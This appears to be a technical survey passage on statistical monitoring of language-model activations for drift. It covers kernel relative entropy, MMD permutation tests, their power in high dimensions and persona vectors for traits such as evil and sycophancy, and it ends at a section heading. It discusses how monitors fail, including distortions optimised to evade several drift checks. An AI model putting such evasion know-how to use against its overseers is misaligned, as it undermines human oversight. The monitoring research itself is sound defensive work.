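Write φ(x) for the feature vector of a point x. Bach works with the uncentred covariance operator $\Sigma_P$, the average of $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^{\top}$ over draws from P. Its eigenvalues are never negative. If k(x,x) = 1 for every x, as with the Gaussian kernel, they also sum to 1, so they look like a list of probabilities. Physicists describe the state of a quantum system by an operator with these two properties, which they call a density matrix, and they already had a relative entropy for comparing two of them. Bach applies it to kernels:

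$$D(\Sigma_P\,\|\,\Sigma_Q)=\mathrm{Tr}\big[\Sigma_P(\log\Sigma_P-\log\Sigma_Q)\big].$$

The logarithm of an operator has the same eigenvectors, with the logarithm taken of each eigenvalue. If the two operators share their eigenvectors, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and $\nu_i$, the formula becomes $\sum_i\lambda_i\log(\lambda_i/\nu_i)$, the ordinary KL divergence between two lists of probabilities. This happens, for example, on a finite set of points when the kernel is 1 for identical points and 0 for different ones. The eigenvalues are then the probabilities of the points, so the kernel relative entropy equals the true KL.

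Most kernels give different points some similarity, which lowers the kernel relative entropy below the true KL. Suppose there are only two points, a and b. P gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and Q gives them 0.5 each, so the true KL is 0.368 nats. With k(a,b) = 0.6, $\Sigma_P$ has eigenvalues of about 0.939 and 0.061, $\Sigma_Q$ has eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.2, and the kernel relative entropy is 0.270 nats.

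### Between two KL divergences

Bach proves that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\tilde P\,\|\,\tilde Q)\;\le\;D(\Sigma_P\,\|\,\Sigma_Q)\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $\tilde P$ and $\tilde Q$ are blurred versions of P and Q.

The upper bound follows from the joint convexity of quantum relative entropy. At a single point x, the relative entropy between $\varphi(x)\varphi(x)^{\top}$ and the same operator multiplied by q(x)/p(x) is log(p(x)/q(x)), and the average of this over P is the true KL. Averaging the two operators over P gives $\Sigma_P$ and $\Sigma_Q$, and by convexity $D(\Sigma_P\|\Sigma_Q)$ is at most the true KL.

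For the lower bound, Bach uses the fact that performing the same measurement on two quantum states cannot make them easier to tell apart. He picks a measurement whose outcomes are points in the data space, distributed as P or Q after a random blur. The kernel determines how wide the blur is. In the two-point example, the blur moves a tenth of each point's probability to the other point, so P becomes (0.82, 0.18) and Q stays the same. The KL between the blurred distributions is 0.222 nats, compared with 0.270 for the kernel relative entropy and 0.368 for the KL between P and Q.

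The upper bound is more useful for monitoring because it lets us interpret the kernel relative entropy in terms of log-odds, which we can't do with Minh's divergence. If the kernel relative entropy is 0.270 nats, each independent draw from P adds, on average, at least 0.270 to the log-odds in favour of P.

Bach assumes that the data lie in a compact set and that the kernel is continuous and positive definite, with k(x,x) = 1. The upper bound also holds if k(x,x) is at most 1. For the divergence to be zero only when P = Q, k² must be universal, which it is whenever k is, as with the Gaussian kernel. The linear kernel satisfies k(x,x) = 1 only if every activation is scaled to length 1, and even then it cannot distinguish x from −x, since both give the same operator.

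A narrower kernel blurs the densities less, which brings the value closer to the true KL. Bach shows that for smooth, strictly positive densities on a d-dimensional torus (a cube whose opposite faces are joined) and a kernel of width σ, the gap is at most $d\sigma^2/16$ times a constant that depends on the densities. But narrower kernels need more data. When he balances the blurring error against the sampling error for the closely related problem of estimating entropy, the rate is $n^{-2/(d+4)}$. This is no better than Zhao and Lai's nearest-neighbour rate and is far too slow when d is the width of a language model, so in practice one has to fix the kernel and accept a lower bound on the KL.

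### Why finite samples need mixing

The formula fails on real samples, again because a finite sample leaves most eigenvalues at zero. If a point in the first sample has a feature vector outside the span of the second sample's feature vectors, $\Sigma_P$ puts weight on a direction where $\Sigma_Q$ has eigenvalue zero, and the logarithm of zero makes the divergence infinite. With a Gaussian kernel, the feature vectors of distinct points are linearly independent, so a single point that appears only in the first sample makes the divergence infinite, even when both samples come from the same model on the same stream.

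Chazal, Korba and Bach (2024), in *Statistical and Geometrical Properties of Regularized Kernel Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, solve this by mixing a share α of the first distribution into the second:

$$D_\alpha=D\big(\Sigma_P\,\|\,(1-\alpha)\Sigma_Q+\alpha\Sigma_P\big),\qquad 0<\alpha<1 .$$

$D_\alpha$ is always finite and falls as α grows. It is still a lower bound on the true KL because the mixture is a probability distribution.

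Mixing also imposes a ceiling. The mixture exceeds $\alpha\Sigma_P$ by a positive operator, and the logarithm preserves this ordering, so $\log\big((1-\alpha)\Sigma_Q+\alpha\Sigma_P\big)$ is at least $\log\Sigma_P+\log\alpha$. Since $\Sigma_P$ has trace 1,

$$D_\alpha\le-\log\alpha .$$

The ceiling is 2.30 nats for α = 0.1 and 4.61 nats for α = 0.01. The divergence reaches it when every kernel value between the two distributions is zero, after which it cannot detect further drift.

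To bound how much mixing lowers the value, Chazal and colleagues introduce a constant μ, defined so that no point is more than 1/μ times as likely under P as under Q. Their Proposition 3 states that

$$|D_\alpha-D|\le\Big[\alpha\Big(1+\frac1\mu\Big)+\frac{\alpha^2}{1-\alpha}\Big(1+\frac1{\mu^2}\Big)\Big]\,\big|\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_P\log\Sigma_Q)\big| .$$

In the two-point example, α = 0.1 lowers the value from 0.270 to 0.225 nats, a drop of 0.045, while the bound on the drop is 0.164. The bound becomes much looser with more directions. If $\Sigma_Q$ has 1,000 equal eigenvalues, α = 0.1 and μ = 0.5, the bound is about 2.5 nats. But the density ratio is at most 2, so D and $D_\alpha$ both lie between 0 and log 2 (0.69 nats) and can't differ by more than that.

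### Computing it from Gram matrices

Take m points in the first sample and n in the second, with the same three tables of kernel values as in Minh's method but no centring. The closed form of Chazal and colleagues combines them into one matrix,

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}\frac{\alpha}{m}K_{XX}&\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{mn}}\,K_{XY}\\[4pt]\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{mn}}\,K_{YX}&\frac{1-\alpha}{n}K_{YY}\end{pmatrix},$$

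and then

$$\hat D_\alpha=\mathrm{Tr}\Big[\tfrac1mK_{XX}\log\tfrac1mK_{XX}\Big]-\frac1\alpha\,\mathrm{Tr}_X\big[K\log K\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Tr}_X$ adds up only the first m diagonal entries. One point per sample is enough to check it. If k(x,y) = 0, K is diagonal with entries α and 1 − α, the first term is zero, and the result is −log α, the ceiling. If k(x,y) = 1, K has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so K log K vanishes and the result is zero.

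If the bandwidth is so narrow that the kernel value between any two different points is practically zero, the same calculation gives $\hat D_\alpha = -\log \alpha$ for samples of any size, even when both samples come from the same distribution.

The cost grows as (m + n)³. With 10,000 points in each sample, K has 20,000 rows and takes up 3.2 gigabytes.

### The finite-sample bound

Proposition 4 of Chazal and colleagues bounds the average error of this estimate. It assumes independent draws and α of at most 1/2. For two samples of n points each,

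$$\mathbb E\,|\hat D_\alpha-D_\alpha|\le\frac{35}{\alpha\mu\sqrt n}\big(2\sqrt c+\log n\big)+\frac1n\Big(1+\frac1\mu+\frac{2c\,(24\log n)^2}{\alpha\mu^2}\Big),$$

where

$$c=\int_0^\infty\sup_x\big\langle\varphi(x),(\Sigma_P+\beta I)^{-1}\varphi(x)\big\rangle^2\,d\beta .$$

The inner product is large when φ(x) points in directions where P has little weight, so c depends on the most unusual point x.

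With α = 0.1, μ = 0.5, c = 1 and n = 10,000, the first term is 7 × 11.21, or about 78 nats. The second is 2 × (24 × 9.21)² / (αμ²n), where αμ² = 0.025, or about 391 nats. The bound is therefore about 469 nats. But the true value and the estimate both lie between 0 and 2.3 nats, so the error can't exceed 2.3 nats whatever the data, and the theorem adds nothing here. With the same constants, the bound falls below 2.3 nats only at about 48 million points per sample.

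These assumptions are also generous. Setting μ = 0.5 means that no activation has become more than twice as likely, which would be mild drift. If P produces activations that Q never does, no positive μ exists. Chazal and colleagues give a second bound for this case, without μ, but it exceeds 2,000 nats with the same α, c and n.

By convexity and Jensen's inequality, $\hat D_\alpha$ is too high on average. An estimate from finite samples can therefore exceed the KL divergence, even though the true $D_\alpha$ is a lower bound on it.

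### Whether c hides the dimension

The dimension of the activations does not appear in the bound, but it can enter through c. A simple argument shows how. Replace the supremum over x with the average over P, which can only make the integral smaller. The average is $\sum_i\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\beta)$, the effective dimension at β. It is at least $1/(\lambda_1+\beta)$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $\Sigma_P$, because the eigenvalues sum to 1. Squaring this and integrating gives

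$$c\ge\frac1{\lambda_1}.$$

So c is never below 1, and it equals 1 only if every point has the same feature vector, up to sign. The worked bound therefore used the best possible value of c. Dividing the sample size by the Gram matrix's largest eigenvalue gives a rough estimate of $1/\lambda_1$.

For the uniform distribution on the torus, Bach bounds c by a constant times $\sigma^{-d}$. The actual value of c also grows exponentially with the dimension d, because the largest eigenvalue for his kernel is $\tanh(\sigma/2)^d$. With σ = 1, c is at least 2,250 in ten dimensions and more than 10³³ in a hundred.

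With the linear kernel, c is exactly d for the random d-dimensional unit vectors from the discussion of Wasserstein distance. This is because all d eigenvalues are 1/d, and the inner product in the definition of c is 1/(1/d + β) for every x. At Gaperon's width, c would be 4,096.

This affects the estimate itself as well as the bound. Draw two samples of 1,000 such vectors from the same distribution in 4,096 dimensions. The first sample occupies at most 1,000 directions and the true distribution occupies all 4,096 equally, so they look different even though nothing has changed. With α = 0.1, the *null value*, which is what an estimator returns on average when both samples come from the same distribution, is at least

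$$\log\frac{1/1000}{0.1/1000+0.9/4096}=1.14\ \text{nats}.$$

The correct answer is 0 and the ceiling is 2.30.

Real activations are unlikely to spread evenly across all their dimensions, and a wide kernel can keep $\lambda_1$ large. But c also depends on rare inputs. If one kind of token appears once in 100,000 tokens and its activations resemble no others, c is at least about 100,000. Chazal and colleagues also take the supremum over all of $\mathbb R^d$, which makes c infinite for a Gaussian kernel, because points far from the data resemble nothing in the sample. The theorem needs x restricted to a bounded region containing both distributions, as in Bach's original setting.

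### What the experiments show

In their main concentration experiment, Chazal and colleagues drew samples from two 10-dimensional Gaussians with different means and variances. They used the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ²) with σ = 10 and repeated each setting 50 times. The estimates settled as the samples grew, and faster for larger α, in line with the bound. However, the bound does not cover this experiment, because Gaussian data are unbounded and the kernel is Gaussian, which makes c infinite.

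The estimate converged faster in two dimensions than in ten. This is only weak evidence that dimension affects convergence, because the two-dimensional runs also used a different bandwidth, σ = 2.

Chazal and colleagues mainly wanted to move a cloud of points towards a target by gradient descent. In one test, the target was three separate rings, with 100 points in each sample. Minimising MMD left some points off the rings, whereas with kernel relative entropy the points followed the rings closely. This suggests that kernel relative entropy is more sensitive to activations in regions where the reference has none. But gradient descent only requires the direction in which to move the points, so the test does not show that the value in nats is accurate.

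### Related divergences

One way to avoid choosing α is to compare both distributions with their even mixture. Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo (2023), in *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence*, define

$$D_{JS}=S\Big(\frac{\Sigma_P+\Sigma_Q}2\Big)-\frac{S(\Sigma_P)+S(\Sigma_Q)}2,\qquad S(\Sigma)=-\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma\log\Sigma).$$

This is the average of $D_{1/2}$ in the two directions. It is symmetric, never exceeds log 2, and is a lower bound on the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence. It is also at least one eighth of the squared MMD computed with the kernel k².

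Minh's method does not assume that the data are Gaussian in the RKHS, although Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo object that Log-Det divergences do. It does summarize the feature vectors with Gaussians, which may describe them badly. Kernel relative entropy does not use Gaussian summaries.

The function S is the order-1 case of matrix-based Rényi entropy, which goes back to *Measures of Entropy from Data Using Infinitely Divisible Kernels* (2012). For any other positive order s, the entropy is $\log\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^s)/(1-s)$. Matrix-based entropy measures the spread of a single sample, so two quite different samples can have the same value. At order 2, it is minus the logarithm of the average squared kernel value over all pairs, so it needs no eigenvalues and is particularly fast to compute.

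The order also affects how much data is needed. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) studies the exponential of these entropies, a measure of diversity. For orders of 2 and above, it proves convergence at a rate that does not depend on the dimension of the feature vectors. For an order s from 1 up to 2, the sample size in its guarantee grows as that dimension to the power 2 − s. Kernel relative entropy contains an order-1 entropy, for which the required sample grows in proportion to the feature dimension. This agrees with the example of random unit vectors.

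*Kernel Trace Distance* (2025) uses the trace norm to build another distance on the same operators. Bach's paper shows that kernel relative entropy is at least half the squared trace norm of $\Sigma_P-\Sigma_Q$. Kernel relative entropy therefore shares the trace norm's weakness in high dimensions.

### Cheaper and newer estimators

Random Fourier features reduce the computation. They replace each data point's infinite feature vector with the values of r random waves at that point, and the inner products of these shorter vectors approximate the kernel. *PromptSplit* (2026) uses them with kernel covariance operators to compare generative models. The operators become r-by-r matrices, which take about r²n operations to build from n activations and r³ to decompose. For a million activations and r = 1,000, that is around 10¹² operations, against 10¹⁸ for the full Gram matrix. If the waves come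 in sine and cosine pairs, the approximate kernel satisfies k(x,x) = 1, so the exact divergence is still a lower bound on the KL, but a finite set of waves can miss some differences between distributions.

Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, removes the condition on k(x,x) altogether. He writes the KL divergence as an integral of weighted chi-squared divergences, each of which is a least-squares problem with an explicit solution. Let $m_P$ and $m_Q$ be the average feature vectors. Let $v_i$ be directions in which the second moment under Q is 1 and the second moment under P is $\lambda_i$, chosen so that both matrices are diagonal in them. The new lower bound on the KL is

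$$F=\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i\log\lambda_i-\lambda_i+1}{(\lambda_i-1)^2}\,\big((m_P-m_Q)^{\top}v_i\big)^2 ,$$

with the fraction equal to 1/2 when $\lambda_i=1$. For finite samples, Bach adds a positive constant to every eigenvalue of both second-moment matrices, as Minh does with covariances.

He also subtracts an estimate of the upward bias, which clearly improved accuracy in a one-dimensional simulation. The theoretical rate improves only if the densities have more than d/4 derivatives, which means more than 1,024 for Gaperon. With fixed features, estimating the true KL still suffers from the curse of dimensionality unless smoothness grows in proportion to d.

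F does not require normalised features, so a neural network can learn the features by maximising the lower bound. Bach proves that the error is of order $1/\sqrt n$ in any number of dimensions if the density ratio is smooth enough and depends on only a few directions, and if training finds the best network. The constant may grow exponentially with the number of those directions. He tested this with 10,000 training points in up to 128 dimensions, using two distributions that differed only along the first coordinate of the original data. Learned features remained accurate as he added irrelevant dimensions, but fixed features did not.

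## The case for testing whether distributions differ instead of measuring by how much

Minh's regularised KL and kernel relative entropy both return a number of nats, which the operator of a monitor must use to decide whether to raise an alarm. For that decision, the number's accuracy matters less than how often it would be this large if nothing had changed. A *two-sample test* lets the operator choose a false-alarm rate, say 5%, and raises an alarm with at most that probability when both samples come from the same distribution. Controlling this rate is fairly easy, whereas guaranteeing anything about the true KL divergence is close to impossible.

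### What a sample can guarantee about KL divergence

Suppose a method takes N points and returns a number B such that, for any P and Q, KL(P‖Q) is at least B with probability 1 − δ. McAllester and Stratos (2018) prove in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that B is below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, however large the true divergence. From a million activations, such a method can certify at most about 13.8 nats. If activations had 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates and every variance doubled, the true KL divergence would be 396 nats, and certifying that would take around 10¹⁷² activations.

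The proof uses a decoy. Let Q′ be a distribution that draws from Q with probability 1 − 1/N and from P with probability 1/N. Its density is at least p/N everywhere, so KL(P‖Q′) is at most ln N, and on samples from Q′ the method may exceed ln N with probability at most δ. But N draws from Q′ have at least a one in four chance of containing no draw from P, and such a sample looks exactly like a sample from Q. On samples from Q, the method can therefore exceed ln N with probability at most 4δ. (The decoy is the same mixture that Chazal and colleagues use to keep kernel relative entropy finite, with α = 1/N, and their ceiling of −log α becomes ln N.)

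The limit holds even when P is known exactly and only Q has to be sampled. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states it for the case where both distributions are known only from samples, as in drift monitoring. McAllester and Stratos point out that the limit does not rule out larger guarantees for methods based on assumptions about the distributions. A method without a guarantee may also still happen to be accurate.

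Upper bounds are worse, because no finite upper bound can hold with high confidence for every pair of distributions. If P gives a probability of one in a billion to a region where Q gives zero, the KL divergence is infinite, yet a million draws will almost certainly miss that region. *Estimation of KL Divergence* (2016) notes that outcomes that are very rare under Q cause similar problems in discrete data.

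Assuming smooth densities helps only in low dimensions, because even the best estimator then runs into the slow rates that Zhao and Lai proved.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

Testing whether two distributions differ requires only a statistic that tends to be larger when they do, not an estimate of KL divergence. The usual choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance D in Minh's formula. Its square compares the average similarity within each distribution with the average similarity between them.

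For samples $x_1,\ldots,x_m$ and $y_1,\ldots,y_n$, Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, give the standard unbiased estimator:

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The unbiased estimate leaves out the comparison of each point with itself. Minh's D² keeps those terms, which always equal 1 for a Gaussian kernel and bias the estimate upwards. With 1,000 points per sample and an average similarity of 0.4 between different points, the biased estimate averages 0.0012 when the two distributions are identical. The unbiased estimate averages zero in that case, so it is sometimes negative.

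The bound on averages that Minh uses applies here too, so the estimation error does not depend on the dimension. With 1,000 points per sample and a Gaussian kernel, the bound implies that, with 95% probability, the distance between the two sample averages is within 0.205 of the true MMD. The largest possible MMD is about 1.41.

That bound would make a poor alarm threshold. In the example above, the distance is typically around 0.035 when nothing has changed, so an alarm set at 0.205 would miss much real drift.

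### Setting the threshold by shuffling

A *permutation test* takes the threshold from the data. It has four steps.

1. Compute the statistic on the two samples.
2. Pool all the points, shuffle them, call the first m the first sample and the rest the second, and compute the statistic again.
3. Repeat this B times.
4. Count the shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one, add 1, and divide by B + 1. The result is the *p-value*. Raise an alarm if it is at most 5%.

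*Post Hoc Inference for Component Attribution in Multivariate Change-Point Detection* (2026) uses this formula to compute the p-value with MMD. The formula adds 1 to count the original arrangement as one of the possible ones.

Suppose each activation is a single number, with older values 1, 2, 3 and 5 and newer values 4, 6, 7 and 8. With the linear kernel, MMD is the gap between the averages, 2.75 and 6.25, so the biased estimate of its square is 12.25. There are only 70 ways to split eight numbers into two groups of four, so we can try them all. Four of them produce a gap at least this large: the actual grouping, {1, 2, 3, 4} against {5, 6, 7, 8}, and the same two with the groups swapped. The p-value is therefore 4/70, or 5.7%, so a monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate does not report drift.

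The test is valid when the observations are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from a single distribution have this property. If nothing has changed, the actual split into old and new is then statistically equivalent to any shuffled split, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values and falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time.

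This argument does not depend on the choice of statistic, and Hagrass and colleagues note that their version of the theorem holds for any statistic. The argument therefore covers Log-Det estimates at any γ and sample size, even if they are far from their true values. If sampling error raises an estimate by a nat when nothing has changed, it raises the shuffled estimates by about as much. The same is true of kernel relative entropy, whose null value of at least 1.14 nats in the earlier example would invalidate a fixed threshold but not this test.

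When the two samples are the same size, the biased and unbiased estimators of MMD give the same p-value in a shuffling test. Shuffling doesn't change the sum of all the kernel values in the pooled table, so both estimators rank the shuffles by the similarity between the two groups.

Zakharov and colleagues saw the benefit on real text. They sampled human-written and machine-written documents from RAID, a public benchmark, and converted each into a vector with the sentence encoder multilingual-e5-large. The original version of their nearest-neighbour test needed careful calibration because its false-alarm rate could differ from the chosen rate. With shuffled labels, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen rate at every sample size they tried, and the test still had strong power.

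The test requires exchangeable samples, but tokens from one document resemble each other, so the operator has to shuffle whole documents instead of individual tokens. A monitor that repeats a 5% test every hour will also raise about one false alarm a day on average.

The number of shuffles also matters, especially when combining several settings. Santoro and Panaretos combine seven values of γ with six bandwidths and raise an alarm if any of the 42 tests does. To keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, they allow each test a rate of only 0.12%, and estimating a threshold that extreme takes many shuffles. In one of Hagrass and colleagues' experiments, which also combined many settings, the false-alarm rate was 9.4% with 100 shuffles and 3.8% with 250. Santoro and Panaretos used 300, which guarantees only that the overall rate is below 42/301, or 14%. The actual rate is probably much lower,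 because the 42 tests overlap heavily and the combined test raised an alarm in only 4% of runs when they simulated a change almost too small to detect.

Every shuffle also repeats part of the computation. For 1,000 points per sample and 300 shuffles, MMD takes about a billion operations, because it only adds up the same kernel values in different groups. Santoro and Panaretos's Log-Det test takes about two trillion, because it inverts a matrix for each shuffle.

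### Power in high dimensions

Shuffling controls the false-alarm rate but doesn't guarantee *power*, the probability of an alarm when the distribution has changed. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm at random 5% of the time would have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would also detect only 5% of real changes.

Kernel tests had a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014) argue in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* that this reputation rested on two mistakes. First, people took the fact that MMD's estimation error doesn't depend on dimension as evidence of power, although the true MMD can shrink as the dimension grows and become harder to tell from zero. Second, some simulations made the problem easier as the dimension grew. For example, if the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian with identity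 covariance moves by 1 in every coordinate, the KL divergence is d/2 nats, so every added dimension moves the two distributions further apart.

They fix this by holding the KL divergence constant. If the mean moves by 1 in a single coordinate, the divergence is 0.5 nats in any dimension. In this experiment, MMD's power fell as the dimension rose, for every bandwidth they tried between 1 and d. They found the same when one coordinate's variance changed, and with Laplace distributions instead of Gaussians.

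For the shift in one coordinate and a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth σ, they derive

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2\,(1+2/\sigma^2)^{d/2+1}} .$$

A common rule, the *median heuristic*, sets σ to the median distance between points, which is of order √d here. With σ = √d, the formula gives about 1/(e(d + 2)), which is 0.03 in 10 dimensions and 0.00009 in 4,096. With a much narrower kernel, MMD shrinks exponentially.

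The problem is less severe than these figures suggest, because the noise also shrinks as the dimension grows. At σ = √d, when nothing has changed, the unbiased estimate from n points per sample has a standard deviation of roughly 1/(n√d). The signal is then about 0.35n/√d standard deviations, so the sample size has to grow only with the square root of the dimension. Reaching three standard deviations takes about 85 points per sample in 100 dimensions and 540 in 4,096. Someone who already knew which coordinate to watch could compare its averages in the two samples and would need 18 points per sample, whatever the dimension.

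Changes in variance are much harder for MMD to detect. Suppose one coordinate's variance rises from 1 to 4, which is a KL divergence of 0.81 nats. MMD² then falls as 1/d², and in 4,096 dimensions the same rough calculation gives a requirement of about 330,000 points per sample. Dividing σ² by ten reduces this to about 33,000, so the median heuristic can require many more points than a smaller bandwidth would.

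Both calculations assume that the variance is spread evenly over all coordinates, but in activations a few directions may hold most of it. In that case, MMD behaves more as it would in lower dimensions for changes in those directions, but it is even worse at detecting changes in other directions.

### Using the covariances

Hagrass and colleagues trace this weakness to the way MMD weights differences. Let R be the even mixture of P and Q, with density r, and let u = p/r − 1 be the relative difference between P and the mixture. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of R's covariance operator and $a_i$ are the components of u along the matching eigenfunctions, then

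$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=4\sum_i\lambda_i\,a_i^2 .$$

The eigenvalues tend to zero, so MMD almost ignores any difference that lies in the later components, which usually describe fine detail. One of their remedies is to replace the weight $\lambda_i$ with $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\gamma)$, which is close to 1 for every eigenvalue well above γ. The new statistic equals

$$\big\langle m_1-m_2,\,(C+\gamma I)^{-1}(m_1-m_2)\big\rangle,$$

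where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the average feature vectors and C is the covariance operator of the mixture. This is twice the mean term of Minh's regularised KL, with C in place of $C_2$.

They prove that with reweighting, the smallest change a test can detect shrinks faster as the sample grows. The gain depends on how smooth u is relative to the kernel and on how fast the eigenvalues fall. In a moderately smooth case with eigenvalues falling as 1/i², the smallest squared distance that MMD can reliably detect shrinks no faster than $N^{-2/3}$, where N is the total number of points. The reweighted test achieves $N^{-8/9}$, the best possible rate. Detecting a squared distance ten times smaller then takes at least 32 times as much data with MMD and about 13 times as much with the reweighted test. These rates leave out constants that can depend on the dimension, so they don't determine how well either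 test works on wide activations.

In simulations with 200 points per sample and up to 100 dimensions, the reweighted test was the most powerful at detecting a change in the variance of a Gaussian. The energy test, which uses plain distances between points, was slightly better at detecting a shift in the mean.

Santoro and Panaretos tested in up to 1,500 dimensions with only 100 points per sample. Their statistic is the full regularised KL, so it compares the covariances as well as using them to weight the means. The table shows how often each test detected each of two changes to a Gaussian with independent coordinates of variance 1. Both changes keep the KL divergence at about 1 nat as the dimension grows, so they are fair in Reddi and colleagues' sense.

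| Change | Dimension | Log-Det test | Reweighted MMD | MMD, several bandwidths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifts by 1 in two coordinates | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | 500 | 77% | 71% | 72% |
| | 1,500 | 34% | 29% | 35% |
| Variance triples in five coordinates | 50 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| | 500 | 99% | 34% | 45% |
| | 1,500 | 83% | 10% | 17% |

When the mean shifts, all three tests lose power at about the same rate, and comparing covariances hardly helps. When the variance changes, the Log-Det test is far more powerful than the other two, and a version without the mean term detected 94% of the changes in 1,500 dimensions. This improvement came from comparing the covariances directly, since reweighting alone did no better than MMD.

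These detection rates are good evidence for using Log-Det divergences as test statistics, but they don't depend on whether the estimates in nats are accurate. The data are also simulated, with independent coordinates, only a few of which change.

### Tests on language-model data

*How fine a change can moments see?* (Kaleche, 2026) applied MMD to streams of sentence embeddings in windows of 200. Kaleche distorted real embeddings in controlled ways and looked for the bandwidth that best detected each distortion. Over 26 measurements, the best bandwidth was a median of 1.12 times the spatial scale of the distortion. When he set the bandwidth using an estimate of that scale from the data, a distorted window scored higher than an undistorted one at least 95% of the time. The median heuristic instead sets the bandwidth from the overall spread of the data, which can make it much too wide for detecting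 a fine change.

Kaleche also optimised distortions to leave the mean, the covariance, the nearest-neighbour density and a fourth-moment statistic nearly unchanged. These distortions evaded all four checks, and only MMD with a matched bandwidth detected them. However, they were not optimised to evade MMD, so this does not show that MMD would detect distortions made by an attacker who knew about it.

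Other studies reduce each text or token to one number. This avoids the problem of dimension but discards most of the information. These studies often use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, whose statistic is the largest gap between two samples' cumulative distributions. *You've Changed* (2025) applied it to *perplexity*, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model, here GPT-2. The test correctly found no difference between two halves of the same model's output. It also distinguished different mixtures of two models' texts, except in the two cases where only 1% of the texts came from the other model, so it could miss a provider sending 1% of requests to a new model.

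*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) measured how power grows with sample size. It compared the entropy of a model's next-token predictions between two classes of output, across ten models and eight datasets, with 50 to 10,000 tokens per class. Of 3,200 tests, 65% were significant at the 5% level, and some comparisons still lacked power at 10,000 tokens. The median gap was 0.1, and a gap of that size needs about 370 independent tokens per class just to reach the significance threshold. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the number needed in practice is probably higher.

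*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the clearest figures for a running monitor. It monitored the scores of safety classifiers while the inputs changed, and counted a success only if the alarm came after the change began and a matching stream without a change produced no alarm. The monitor succeeded in 694 of 800 cases, or 87%, with false-alarm rates of 2–10% depending on the classifier. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so the failures were alarms that came too early or on the unchanged stream. With windows of 100 inputs, detection took about 40 inputs on average. The slowest combination, Llama Guard on text that switches between languages, took 94.

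None of these studies compares a language model's hidden states before and after a change to the model, so the tests' power for that purpose is unknown.

A test can also be too powerful. It checks whether two distributions are exactly equal, and real traffic is never exactly the same from one period to the next. With 180,000 points per sample, a shift of one hundredth of a standard deviation in a known coordinate is three standard errors from zero. A monitor with a large enough sample will therefore raise an alarm almost every time, and each alarm will be statistically correct but useless to the operator. To ignore harmless drift, the operator has to either decide how large a change matters, which requires a measure of size, or set the threshold from past periods of ordinary traffic instead of from shuffled data.

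## The case for watching chosen directions in activation space

An operator can decide in advance which changes matter and measure only those, instead of testing for any change. The average activation can move in thousands of directions. If one of them separates malicious answers from helpful ones, movement along it deserves more attention than movement along the others.

A single known direction also avoids the problem of high dimension, because projecting an activation onto it gives just one number per input.

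### How to build a persona vector

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced *persona vectors* in 2025. A persona vector points from a model's average activation on responses that lack a trait to its average on responses that show it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure for finding these vectors, which begins with a written description of the trait.

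1. Write some instructions that elicit the trait and others that suppress it.
2. Have the model answer questions under both kinds of instruction. Moskvoretskii and colleagues cross 20 questions with five phrasings, which gives 100 responses per persona.
3. Have a second model score each response for coherence and for the intended persona, and discard the failures.
4. For each remaining response, average the activations over its tokens at a chosen layer.
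5. Average these within each group and subtract:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{trait}}-\bar h_{\text{no trait}} .$$

To measure movement during fine-tuning, run the same prompts through the original model and the fine-tuned one, subtract the average activations, and project the difference onto v:

$$s=\frac{(\bar h_{\text{new}}-\bar h_{\text{old}})\cdot v}{\|v\|} .$$

Suppose activations have two entries, and their averages are (4, 3) with the trait and (1, −1) without it. Then v = (3, 4), which has length 5. If fine-tuning moves the average activation by (2, 1), the reading is (6 + 4)/5 = 2. A move of (4, −3) is larger, but its reading is (12 − 12)/5 = 0.

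The difference between two averages may have nothing to do with how the model produces the trait. To check, researchers add a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and see whether the trait becomes stronger. Moskvoretskii and colleagues ran this test on OLMo-3-7B, a model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. Vectors for evil worked after 0.22% of pretraining, and the same vectors still steered the finished chat model.

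A monitor usually computes v once, from the original model, so it matters whether the direction changes as training continues. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining. A monitor using such an early vector would register about 30% of a movement along the final direction. The direction changed more slowly later in pretraining, which suggests that a vector computed from a finished model may remain useful during fine-tuning.

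*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to predict and control the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. The paper also suggests that one direction might be enough, because fine-tuning can act like adding a constant vector to every activation. If that vector is a multiple of v, then s measures it completely.

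### Seven traits during fine-tuning

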